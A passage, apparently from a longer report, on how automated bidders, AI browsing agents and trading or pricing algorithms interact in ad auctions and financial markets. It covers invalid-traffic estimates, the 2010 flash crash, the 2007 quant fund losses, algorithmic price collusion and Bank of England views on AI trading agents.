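The rule has sometimes not been followed. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* covers a study by the research firm Adalytics of ads shown to three kinds of harmless bot, one of which typically identifies itself as a bot. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* reports that industry sources agreed such bots are among the easiest to spot, yet several companies paid to catch them had missed them.

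Labelling too much traffic as invalid can also cost publishers ad revenue. An advertiser stopped all its spending on the news site Salon after Integral Ad Science reported a rise in invalid traffic there. A strategist for Salon blamed the rise on AI agents and told Digiday that plenty of the site's readers were still people. Raptive, which sells ads for many publishers, looked for the same problem and found too little of this traffic to worry about.

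### Clicks that lead to a sale nobody credits

An agent may click a shoe ad, compare the shoes and report back to its owner, who then buys them without using the agent. This could be common, since agents mostly browse rather than buy. Google attaches an identifier to each ad click to match later events to the ad. If the agent clicked from a remote computer and the owner buys on a phone the next day, the purchase may not carry that identifier.

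If agents make ten of the same 100 clicks at $1 each, and one of their ten owners later buys a pair, the ads have produced 4.6 sales at a cost of $21.74 each. The bidding software counts only 3.6 sales, at $27.78 each, so it cuts the bid to $0.90 although the target would justify $1.15.

If the agents had declared themselves, the shop would have paid for only 90 clicks, and the software would have calculated a cost of exactly $25 and left the bid alone. The platform would have earned nothing for an ad that brought the shop a customer. A platform in that position has little reason to show ads to declared agents or to encourage agents to declare themselves.

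DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) describes a test in which a researcher asked Perplexity's Comet browser to find and buy body lotion. Comet reported dozens of clicks and searches on the way to the checkout. DoubleVerify, which sells ad verification, accepts that such clicks may have business value. The co-founder of Mellow Sleep, a pillow brand, told Digiday that visits from AI assistants already convert at several times the site's average rate, although some of those visitors were probably people following a link rather than agents.

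The industry hasn't settled how to count these clicks. The Media Rating Council, which audits advertising measurement, lists agent activity with a human involved as a "grey area" in *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) and expects to finish new standards by early 2027. *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, by DoubleVerify's chief executive, Zagorski, argues that the term "invalid traffic" no longer adequately describes non-human activity. A bidding model should estimate whether a click makes a sale more likely, which can't be determined from a label that records only whether a person made the click.

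### Estimates from 5% to 40%

The most detailed company figures come from Lunio, which sells protection against invalid clicks. Its *Global Invalid Traffic Report 2026* analysed 2.7 billion ad clicks across six platforms, in accounts where Lunio's software monitored the traffic but blocked nothing. A later Lunio study, summarised in MediaPost's *The $1M Advertising Drain*, covers 414 million clicks on retail ads.

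| Source | Period | What was counted | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPost, from Lunio | October 2025 to June 2026 | Clicks on retailers' ads | 4.18%, rising to 5.54% |
| Lunio | Year to July 2025 | Clicks on ads in all industries | 8.51% |
| DoubleVerify | 2025 | Clicks by AI bots on unprotected ads | Up to 15% |
| eMarketer, from Anura | January to June 2026 | Digital ad traffic worldwide | 26%, rising to 40% |

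Much of the spread comes from where the ads ran. Lunio's overall rate was 8.51%, but the rate was 5.21% for Google search ads, 20.62% for ads on Google's partner video sites and 24.20% for TikTok ads. Among websites that carry Google's display ads, the rate was 0.76% on the *New York Times* and more than 50% on several obscure gaming sites. A sample with many video ads would give a high average even if everyone counted the same way.

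The definitions differ too. Lunio's figure includes accidental clicks and price-comparison programs. DoubleVerify's figure covers only AI bots, but it includes crawlers that gather training data, and "up to" means it is a maximum, not an average. Azad and Waters give no single rate because rates vary so widely between advertisers. They add that AI agents are not currently a main cause of abuse compared with older kinds of fraud.

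Whether advertisers paid for these clicks is also in dispute. Lunio presents its figures as traffic that gets past the platforms' own filters, while Google replies that outside tools often flag clicks it has already removed from the bill. Both could be partly right, because Google's filter still lets the visitor through, and a tool that monitors only the shop's site can't distinguish billed clicks from unbilled ones. Lunio estimates that invalid traffic cost advertisers $63 billion in 2025, or 8.51% of all digital ad spending. This estimate assumes that platforms refunded nothing, and it applies a rate measured on clicks to advertising that often isn't sold by the click.

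Reported rates of invalid traffic can also change over time because of how they are measured. Lunio put LinkedIn's rate at 19.88% for the year to July 2025. A different Lunio sample gave 13% for the following quarter and 17.62% for the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn drives the most bot clicks per ad dollar, new report finds*. The steep fall and rise may reflect differences between the studies, which PPC Land's *Only 5.3% of marketers use IVT tools* warns used different samples and methods. Advertisers using one of Google's ad-buying tools learned that their reported invalid traffic was about to double, but only because Google was changing the data set behind the reports, as AdExchanger's *Google Doesn't Expect Online Bot Traffic To Double By Mid-July* explains.

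Anura's 40% is the hardest to accept. Anura also sells fraud detection, and its numbers don't fit together well. It puts 2025 losses at $165 billion out of more than $750 billion, an estimate it calls conservative. That is at most 22%, but Anura gives a fraud rate of 25% to 28% for the same year.

The best check would be a count from the platform's own records by someone with nothing to sell. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes something close, Mike Ryan's analysis of 550 million shopping ad clicks using Google's measure of invalid clicks. He found the highest rate of invalid clicks on Google's display network and the most fraudulent clicks on its partner search sites. The measure includes only the invalid clicks that Google caught.

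None of these estimates separates out agents that act for customers. Those agents' current effect on a typical shop's bids is probably closer to the 0.35% row in the table of sale costs than to the 10% row, and other bots cause most of the rest.

### When bidding programs chased each other

Automated bidding made ad auctions unstable long before AI agents could click on ads. In 2002 the search company Overture, which Yahoo later bought, ran first-price auctions and let advertisers change their bids at any time. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The first advertiser then gives up the top place and drops to the minimum bid of $0.05, the second drops to $0.06, and the bids start rising again.

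Overture also offered an autobidder that did this without supervision. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) examined a year of bids on 1,000 leading keywords and found this "sawtooth" pattern for most keywords most of the time. A model fitted to a few hours of rising bids would have forecast further rises just before the price collapsed, even though shoppers' interest had not changed.

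The cycles could cost the search engine money. If the price spends equal time at every step between $0.05 and $0.60, it averages $0.325, whereas a second-price auction for one slot would bring in $0.60 a click. A Vickrey auction charges each winner for the value its presence takes from the other bidders, so bidders do best by bidding their true value. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that Overture would have earned at least 7% more from a Vickrey auction on popular keywords, which averaged ten or more bidders. Across all keywords, though, the typical estimate was about a third lower than what Overture earned. Edelman and Ostrovsky treat the popular keywords as the better guide because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

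Search engines moved to second-price rules, but some of the chasing continued. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median time before the top advertiser changed was 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser always regained first place within about seven minutes of losing it, while its rival took hours to respond. This suggests that a fast program was competing with a slow program or a person. The researchers could not see the bids, so some of the changes may have had technical causes.

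Present-day autobidders aim for an average cost instead of a position, but they still respond to one another. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, prove that their bids can become chaotic even under second-price rules, meaning that a tiny initial difference grows until long-run prices are unpredictable. One proof constructs a market whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaos. Another needs only two autobidders and two items, provided that each program changes its bids in large steps. The museum's forecast had the same weakness, since it overshot with full refits and settled with half steps. The proofs don't show how often real markets come near chaos.

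### When better predictions help

A platform that worries about agents' clicks could improve its prediction model to distinguish agents from people. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) shows that whether everyone gains from this depends on the auction and on what advertisers have told their autobidders. The paper calls one model better than another if it divides users into finer groups and still predicts the correct average sale rate for each. Separating agents from people improves a model in this sense.

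In a hypothetical auction, two shoe shops each value a sale at $25, and of 100 clicks, 90 come from people and 10 from agents. Shop A sells to 4% of people and no agents. Shop B sells to 3% of people and 6% of agents, perhaps because its shoes are cheaper. A model that can't tell people from agents predicts that 3.6% of clicks will lead to a sale for A and 3.3% for B, so A bids $0.90, B bids $0.825, and A wins every click. If the model can tell them apart, A wins the clicks from people by bidding $1.00 against B's $0.75, and B wins the clicks from agents by bidding $1.50 while A bids nothing.

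The value of the sales rises from $90 to $105, because B now serves the agents. In a first-price auction, the platform's revenue also rises from $90 to $105. In a second-price auction, revenue falls from $82.50 to $67.50, because A now pays only $0.75 for each person's click and B pays nothing, since it faces no competition for the agents.

Badanidiyuru works out when such losses can happen, assuming the autobidders can adjust their bids. A maximum cost applies to each sale, while a target applies to the average cost per sale.

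| Advertisers' instruction | Auction | Can better predictions lower revenue? | Can they lower the value of sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target average cost | First-price | No | No |
| Target average cost | Second-price | Yes | Yes |
| Target average cost and a budget | First-price | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum cost | First-price | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum cost | Second-price | Yes | No |

In the paper's main second-price example, both revenue and the value of sales fall by 6.2%. One ad slot is worth $0.50 to an advertiser that values a sale at $10, and $0.30 to another that values a sale at $1. The finer model shows how well the slot suits the second advertiser, which then outbids the first. It can pay more than the slot is worth to it because it wins another slot for very little and only its average cost has to meet the target. In an example with budgets, revenue falls by 16.8%. These examples were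 built to show that losses can occur, so they are little guide to the size of losses on a typical platform. The theory also assumes that predictions are right on average, but a sudden influx of agents would at first make them wrong.

Badanidiyuru, who works for Uber, which owns such an ad system, advises platforms to test a new model before relying on it, but a short test can mislead. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024) considers a platform that switches from second-price to first-price auctions. Revenue holds up or rises at first because advertisers have not yet changed their targets. Then they notice they are getting less for their money, lower their targets on that platform and raise them on cheaper ones. A platform that measured only the early weeks could adopt the worse design.

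### Programs that learn to bid less

Sellers on Amazon can use software to set both their prices and their ad bids. Zhao and Berman simulated two sellers who did this with Q-learning programs, on a page with one sponsored place above two ordinary listings. The simulated shoppers varied in patience, and the impatient ones looked only at the top of the page.

When many shoppers are impatient, the sponsored place is valuable, so ordinary competition drives up bids and sellers pass the cost on in their prices. The learning programs instead settled on low bids, which made advertising cheaper. Prices fell below the competitive level and more people bought. Pricing programs usually tend to learn to charge too much, because sellers gain jointly from high prices. The result reversed here because sellers also gain jointly from low ad costs. The platform lost advertising revenue but could gain more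 from its commission on the extra sales. Raising the minimum bid did not help the platform, because the programs then moved even further towards low bids.

Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern in records of about two million products under more than 2,000 Amazon search terms. They estimated how impatient shoppers were from how sales changed with a product's position, and how much sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices moved together. Prices were lower where sellers used algorithms heavily and shoppers were impatient, as the simulation predicts. This is the closest thing to field evidence on bidding programs that learn to bid less aggressively against each other, but it is indirect because the low bids are inferred from prices. Sellers' prices can also move together for other reasons, such as a shared supplier.

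The Media Rating Council lists algorithmic collusion among the risks that its new standards for ad auctions should address. Such collusion can make predictions wrong even where it benefits shoppers. A platform that estimates the value of a click from advertisers' bids assumes that the advertisers are competing. If their bidding programs have learned not to compete, bids will be low however much the clicks are worth, and the platform could mistake the low bids for a fall in shoppers' interest.

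## Records of trading and pricing algorithms that react to each other

Stock and currency traders began automating in the 1990s, and exchanges recorded every trade. Those records are the longest account of programs gradually replacing people in a market, though almost none involve language models.

In a 2011 study of the New York Stock Exchange, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld put algorithmic trading at close to zero in the mid-1990s. They quoted an estimate that high-frequency traders alone accounted for as much as 73% of American share trading by 2009. These are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and that usually end the day holding very little. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, wrote in 2010 that estimates for these firms were typically 50% or higher.

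Currency trading changed faster. Alain Chaboud, a Federal Reserve economist, and his colleagues studied a platform on which banks trade currencies with one another. The platform labels every order as coming from a person or a computer, so nobody has to guess which it was from behaviour, as websites do. In 2003, computers took part in almost no trades. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60% of euro-dollar trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

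These percentages are larger than programs' share of the orders. If programs place a share α of the orders and orders are matched at random, a fraction 1 − (1 − α)² of trades have a program on at least one side. A figure of 60% then corresponds to an α of about 37%, and 80% to about 55%.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American stock-index future fell more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

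A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a falling market. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Traders use rules like this because selling a small fraction of the volume in a busy market seldom moves the price much. Like many market models, the rule treats volume as a sign of willing buyers.

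In an invented example, people trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves whatever happens, and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Other programs pass these contracts around, so each one changes hands k times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If volume was V in the last minute, it will be 10,000 + 0.09 × k × V in the next.

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Volume per minute once it settles | Contracts the program sells per minute |
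|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 6 | 21,700 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Every row has the same number of lasting buyers. The product 0.09 × k works like the multiplier in the museum forecast, and volume never settles once the product passes 1.

On May 6 the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or roughly 2,700 a minute. According to the regulators' report, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about 49% of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, the program could sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, enough to absorb about 23 seconds of the program's selling at its average pace.

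The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall. Trading in many individual shares was more disrupted, with more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities taking place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers, some of whom had standing instructions to sell if a price fell to a set level.

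The exchange disputed the blame placed on the fund company. In a reply reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being filled. Both figures use volume as the measure, as the selling program did. A better measure is how much the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell soon afterwards were prepared to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them on any of the four days studied, so the order was more than twelve times that amount.

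The order was probably not the only cause. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found that, hours before the crash, dealers were at unusual risk of losing to better-informed traders, and other work suggesting that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same share index broke down. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on May 6. He pleaded guilty the following year. His method worked on any program that used waiting orders to judge what other traders wanted to do.

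### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade, but not what software it used. They looked for accounts whose holdings stayed small and repeatedly returned to their usual level over the three days before the crash. They classed the most active of these accounts as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, then compared each group's second-by-second buying with price changes.

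High Frequency Traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, both on the three quiet days and during the crash on May 6. Market Makers normally do the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. A model fitted to the quiet days would still have described the High Frequency Traders correctly during the crash. But it would have been wrong about the market as a whole, because no seller on the quiet days was large enough to show how small a position the intermediaries would hold.

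From May 3 to 5, when the fast traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for 20 seconds. One explanation is that they noticed news slightly sooner and bought from slower traders who had not yet raised their prices.

### Trading halts and price limits

The five-second pause came from a safeguard that the exchange had installed before the crash. The safeguard stopped trading when a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded, so there was no new volume for the selling program to follow. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

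Share exchanges had no comparable protection for individual companies, and regulators added it in stages. From June 2010, a large company's shares stopped trading for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A system called limit up-limit down replaced this rule from 2013. It forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the market-wide halts, which the 2010 crash had not triggered. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

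Trading halts can also cause pricing errors. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities. Some exchange-traded funds fell much further than the shares they held, partly because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its holdings were not trading.

Traders can also react to the prospect of a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the limit stopped them, which pushed the index closer to the limit. Regulators suspended the rule after four days. American limits have not failed in this way, perhaps because there is a wider gap between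 the fall that pauses trading and the fall that closes the market.

### August 2007, when similar funds sold together

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds lost a great deal of money at once, as their programs amplified one another's losses over several days. These funds choose shares by formula. They buy shares that score well and borrow and sell those that score badly, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancel out.

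Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they reconstructed the episode from public share prices. They simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells the best, and assumed that a fund held $8 of positions for each $1 of its own capital.

| Date in 2007 | Simulated strategy's return | Return on the fund's capital |
|---|---|---|
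| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept to the strategy all week would have lost about 25% of its capital by Thursday night but finished the week about 7% down. Giving up on Thursday would have left it with the full 25% loss. Many funds had little choice but to close positions, because lenders limit how much a fund can borrow against its capital. A fund with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions lost $4.6 million on the Tuesday, and had to close about $37 million of positions to get back to a ratio of eight to one. These sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned.

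Khandani and Lo proposed that the rapid sale of one large portfolio, perhaps by a firm that needed cash after losses on mortgages, set off the rest. Their later work, with more strategies and detailed trading data, suggested that the selling had begun in July and that market makers pulled back on August 8. The broad market rose on August 7 and 8, so a risk model that followed only the index would have missed the trouble. Goldman Sachs's finance chief told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Moves that large are practically impossible if the model is right, which is good evidence that such models left out what other funds held.

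The reconstruction fits the timing, the sudden recovery and the narrow range of shares affected. It remains an inference, because Khandani and Lo never saw who sold what. People designed these funds and could override them. The funds held similar portfolios because their designers had tested similar ideas on the same price history, so the correlation did not require a shared software supplier.

### Automated markets on ordinary days

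Crashes are rare, and studies of normal trading are much more favourable to automation. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, when software began updating the displayed best prices that clerks had previously entered by hand. The faster updates suited trading programs. The exchange introduced the software a few stocks at a time, so the researchers could compare stocks that already had it with stocks still waiting for it.

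For shares in large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made displayed prices reflect new information sooner. The study found no clear benefit for small companies. Its data come from a period when share prices were generally rising, so they are of little use for predicting how trading programs behave in a panic.

Chaboud and colleagues tested whether trading programs behave alike, using a method simple enough to apply elsewhere. If computers place half of all orders and buyers and sellers meet at random, a quarter of trades should have a computer on both sides. If the computers all want to buy dollars at the same moment, they have to buy from people, so fewer than a quarter of trades are between two computers. Chaboud and colleagues found fewer of these trades than random matching would produce, and concluded that the computers' strategies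 were less varied than people's.

Yet they found no evidence that this similarity made exchange rates more volatile. Exchange rates became more consistent with one another as computers' share of trading grew. Someone who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars should end up with the same amount, apart from costs, and chances to profit from this round trip became less common. Programs that all spot the same mispricing correct it by trading, so their similarity does no harm. The funds of August 2007 were alike in a more dangerous way, because they all had to sell after losing money.

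### Sellers that price against each other

Sellers' pricing programs can also drive one another's prices up. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. The other seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. The higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened.

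If both programs update their prices once a day, a book that starts at $100 passes $1 million in 39 days. Each program used a sensible model of a human rival, who would presumably have noticed the price climbing. Neither program checked whether anyone wanted the book, so a forecaster who used the listed price to measure demand would have been badly misled.

Petrol stations provide better evidence, because motorists actually paid the prices. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Nobody recorded which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for stations that abruptly changed how they priced, for example by adjusting prices more often or responding to rivals faster. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in other ways, so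 they also used each brand's overall adoption to predict whether its individual stations would adopt.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that petrol stations adopting pricing software raised their profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed and only one adopted the software, margins did not change. Where both adopted it, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year after the second adoption. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, as pricing programs do in simulations. However, Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, and they inferred which stations had adopted it instead of observing adoption directly.

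A model of drivers' behaviour can become wrong when a rival starts using faster pricing software, as an invented example shows. A station sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €400. Years of records show that when it raises its price by a cent, its rival takes a day to respond and sales fall to 4,000 litres, which earns €360. Its pricing model therefore predicts that the increase would reduce earnings. If the rival now uses software that follows within minutes, sales fall only to 4,900 litres and the station earns €441. Drivers respond to the price difference exactly as before, but the model's estimate of their response was correct only when the rival took a day to follow.

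### AI agents in finance in 2026

Firms so far use few autonomous AI agents in trading. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She relied on a Financial Markets Standards Board review that presents practitioners' views, and added that this could change quickly.

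The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 that gives some idea of how much firms let agents do. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people made, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures aren't estimates of α for any market, because they are shares of firms, including many that don't trade, and a firm counts even if its only agent sorts invoices. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited.

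The Bank of England's tone has nevertheless changed. Hall (2024), *Monsters in the deep?*, had already explored how firms' AI models might threaten financial stability. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Speeches* list includes his address to a quantitative finance workshop on November 11, 2026, titled *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

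Hall's three risks have some precedent in the records of older algorithms. The petrol stations are the best field evidence of collusion, and the 2007 funds and the 2010 crash show volatility and buyers withdrawing. The Bank has no comparable record for language-model agents, so it is using simulations to produce evidence. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes tests focused on herding, and Breeden named the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

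### From fixed rules to language models

Some of the older findings don't depend on how a program reaches its decisions. Trading volume overstates the number of willing buyers whenever traders resell to one another, whether they use a formula or a language model. Any group of heavily indebted investors with similar holdings can repeat the losses of August 2007. An AI adviser might produce such similar holdings faster than the 2007 researchers did, since it could give thousands of clients the same portfolio within days.

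A five-second pause gave the trading programs of 2010 ample time to respond to new prices, because they could place many orders in a second. But a language model that takes half a minute to read the news and reason about it would still be working when trading resumed, and a person would take even longer. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of this problem among members of the consortium, which advises on AI in finance. They noted that agents may shorten decision times in ways that strain kill switches and the usual process of passing a problem up to a human supervisor. A halt designed for agents would have to last long enough for both the agents and their supervisors to respond, which probably means minutes.

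Anyone who knew the selling program's 9% figure and the likely volume could also calculate in advance how fast it would sell. A language-model agent's reaction, by contrast, depends on what it reads, as the traffic warning in the road game showed. If an exchange explained a halt in a public notice, the wording might affect trading as much as the halt did. Nobody has tested this in a real market.

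The older studies also relied on telling traders apart. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify the fast traders because they held little and traded constantly. An AI agent that manages a pension might trade twice a month, much as a person would, and its trading pattern would not identify it as an AI. The Financial Policy Committee's concerns relate to this problem, since Business Quarter reports that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

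If exchanges labelled AI agents' orders, as the currency platform labelled computers' orders, researchers could repeat Chaboud's test on them. In a market with a million trades a day where agents placed 10% of the orders on each side, random matching would pair two agents in about 10,000 trades. A count of 7,000 would suggest that agents are often on the same side of the market at the same time. Researchers could run this test on an ordinary day, without waiting for a crash.
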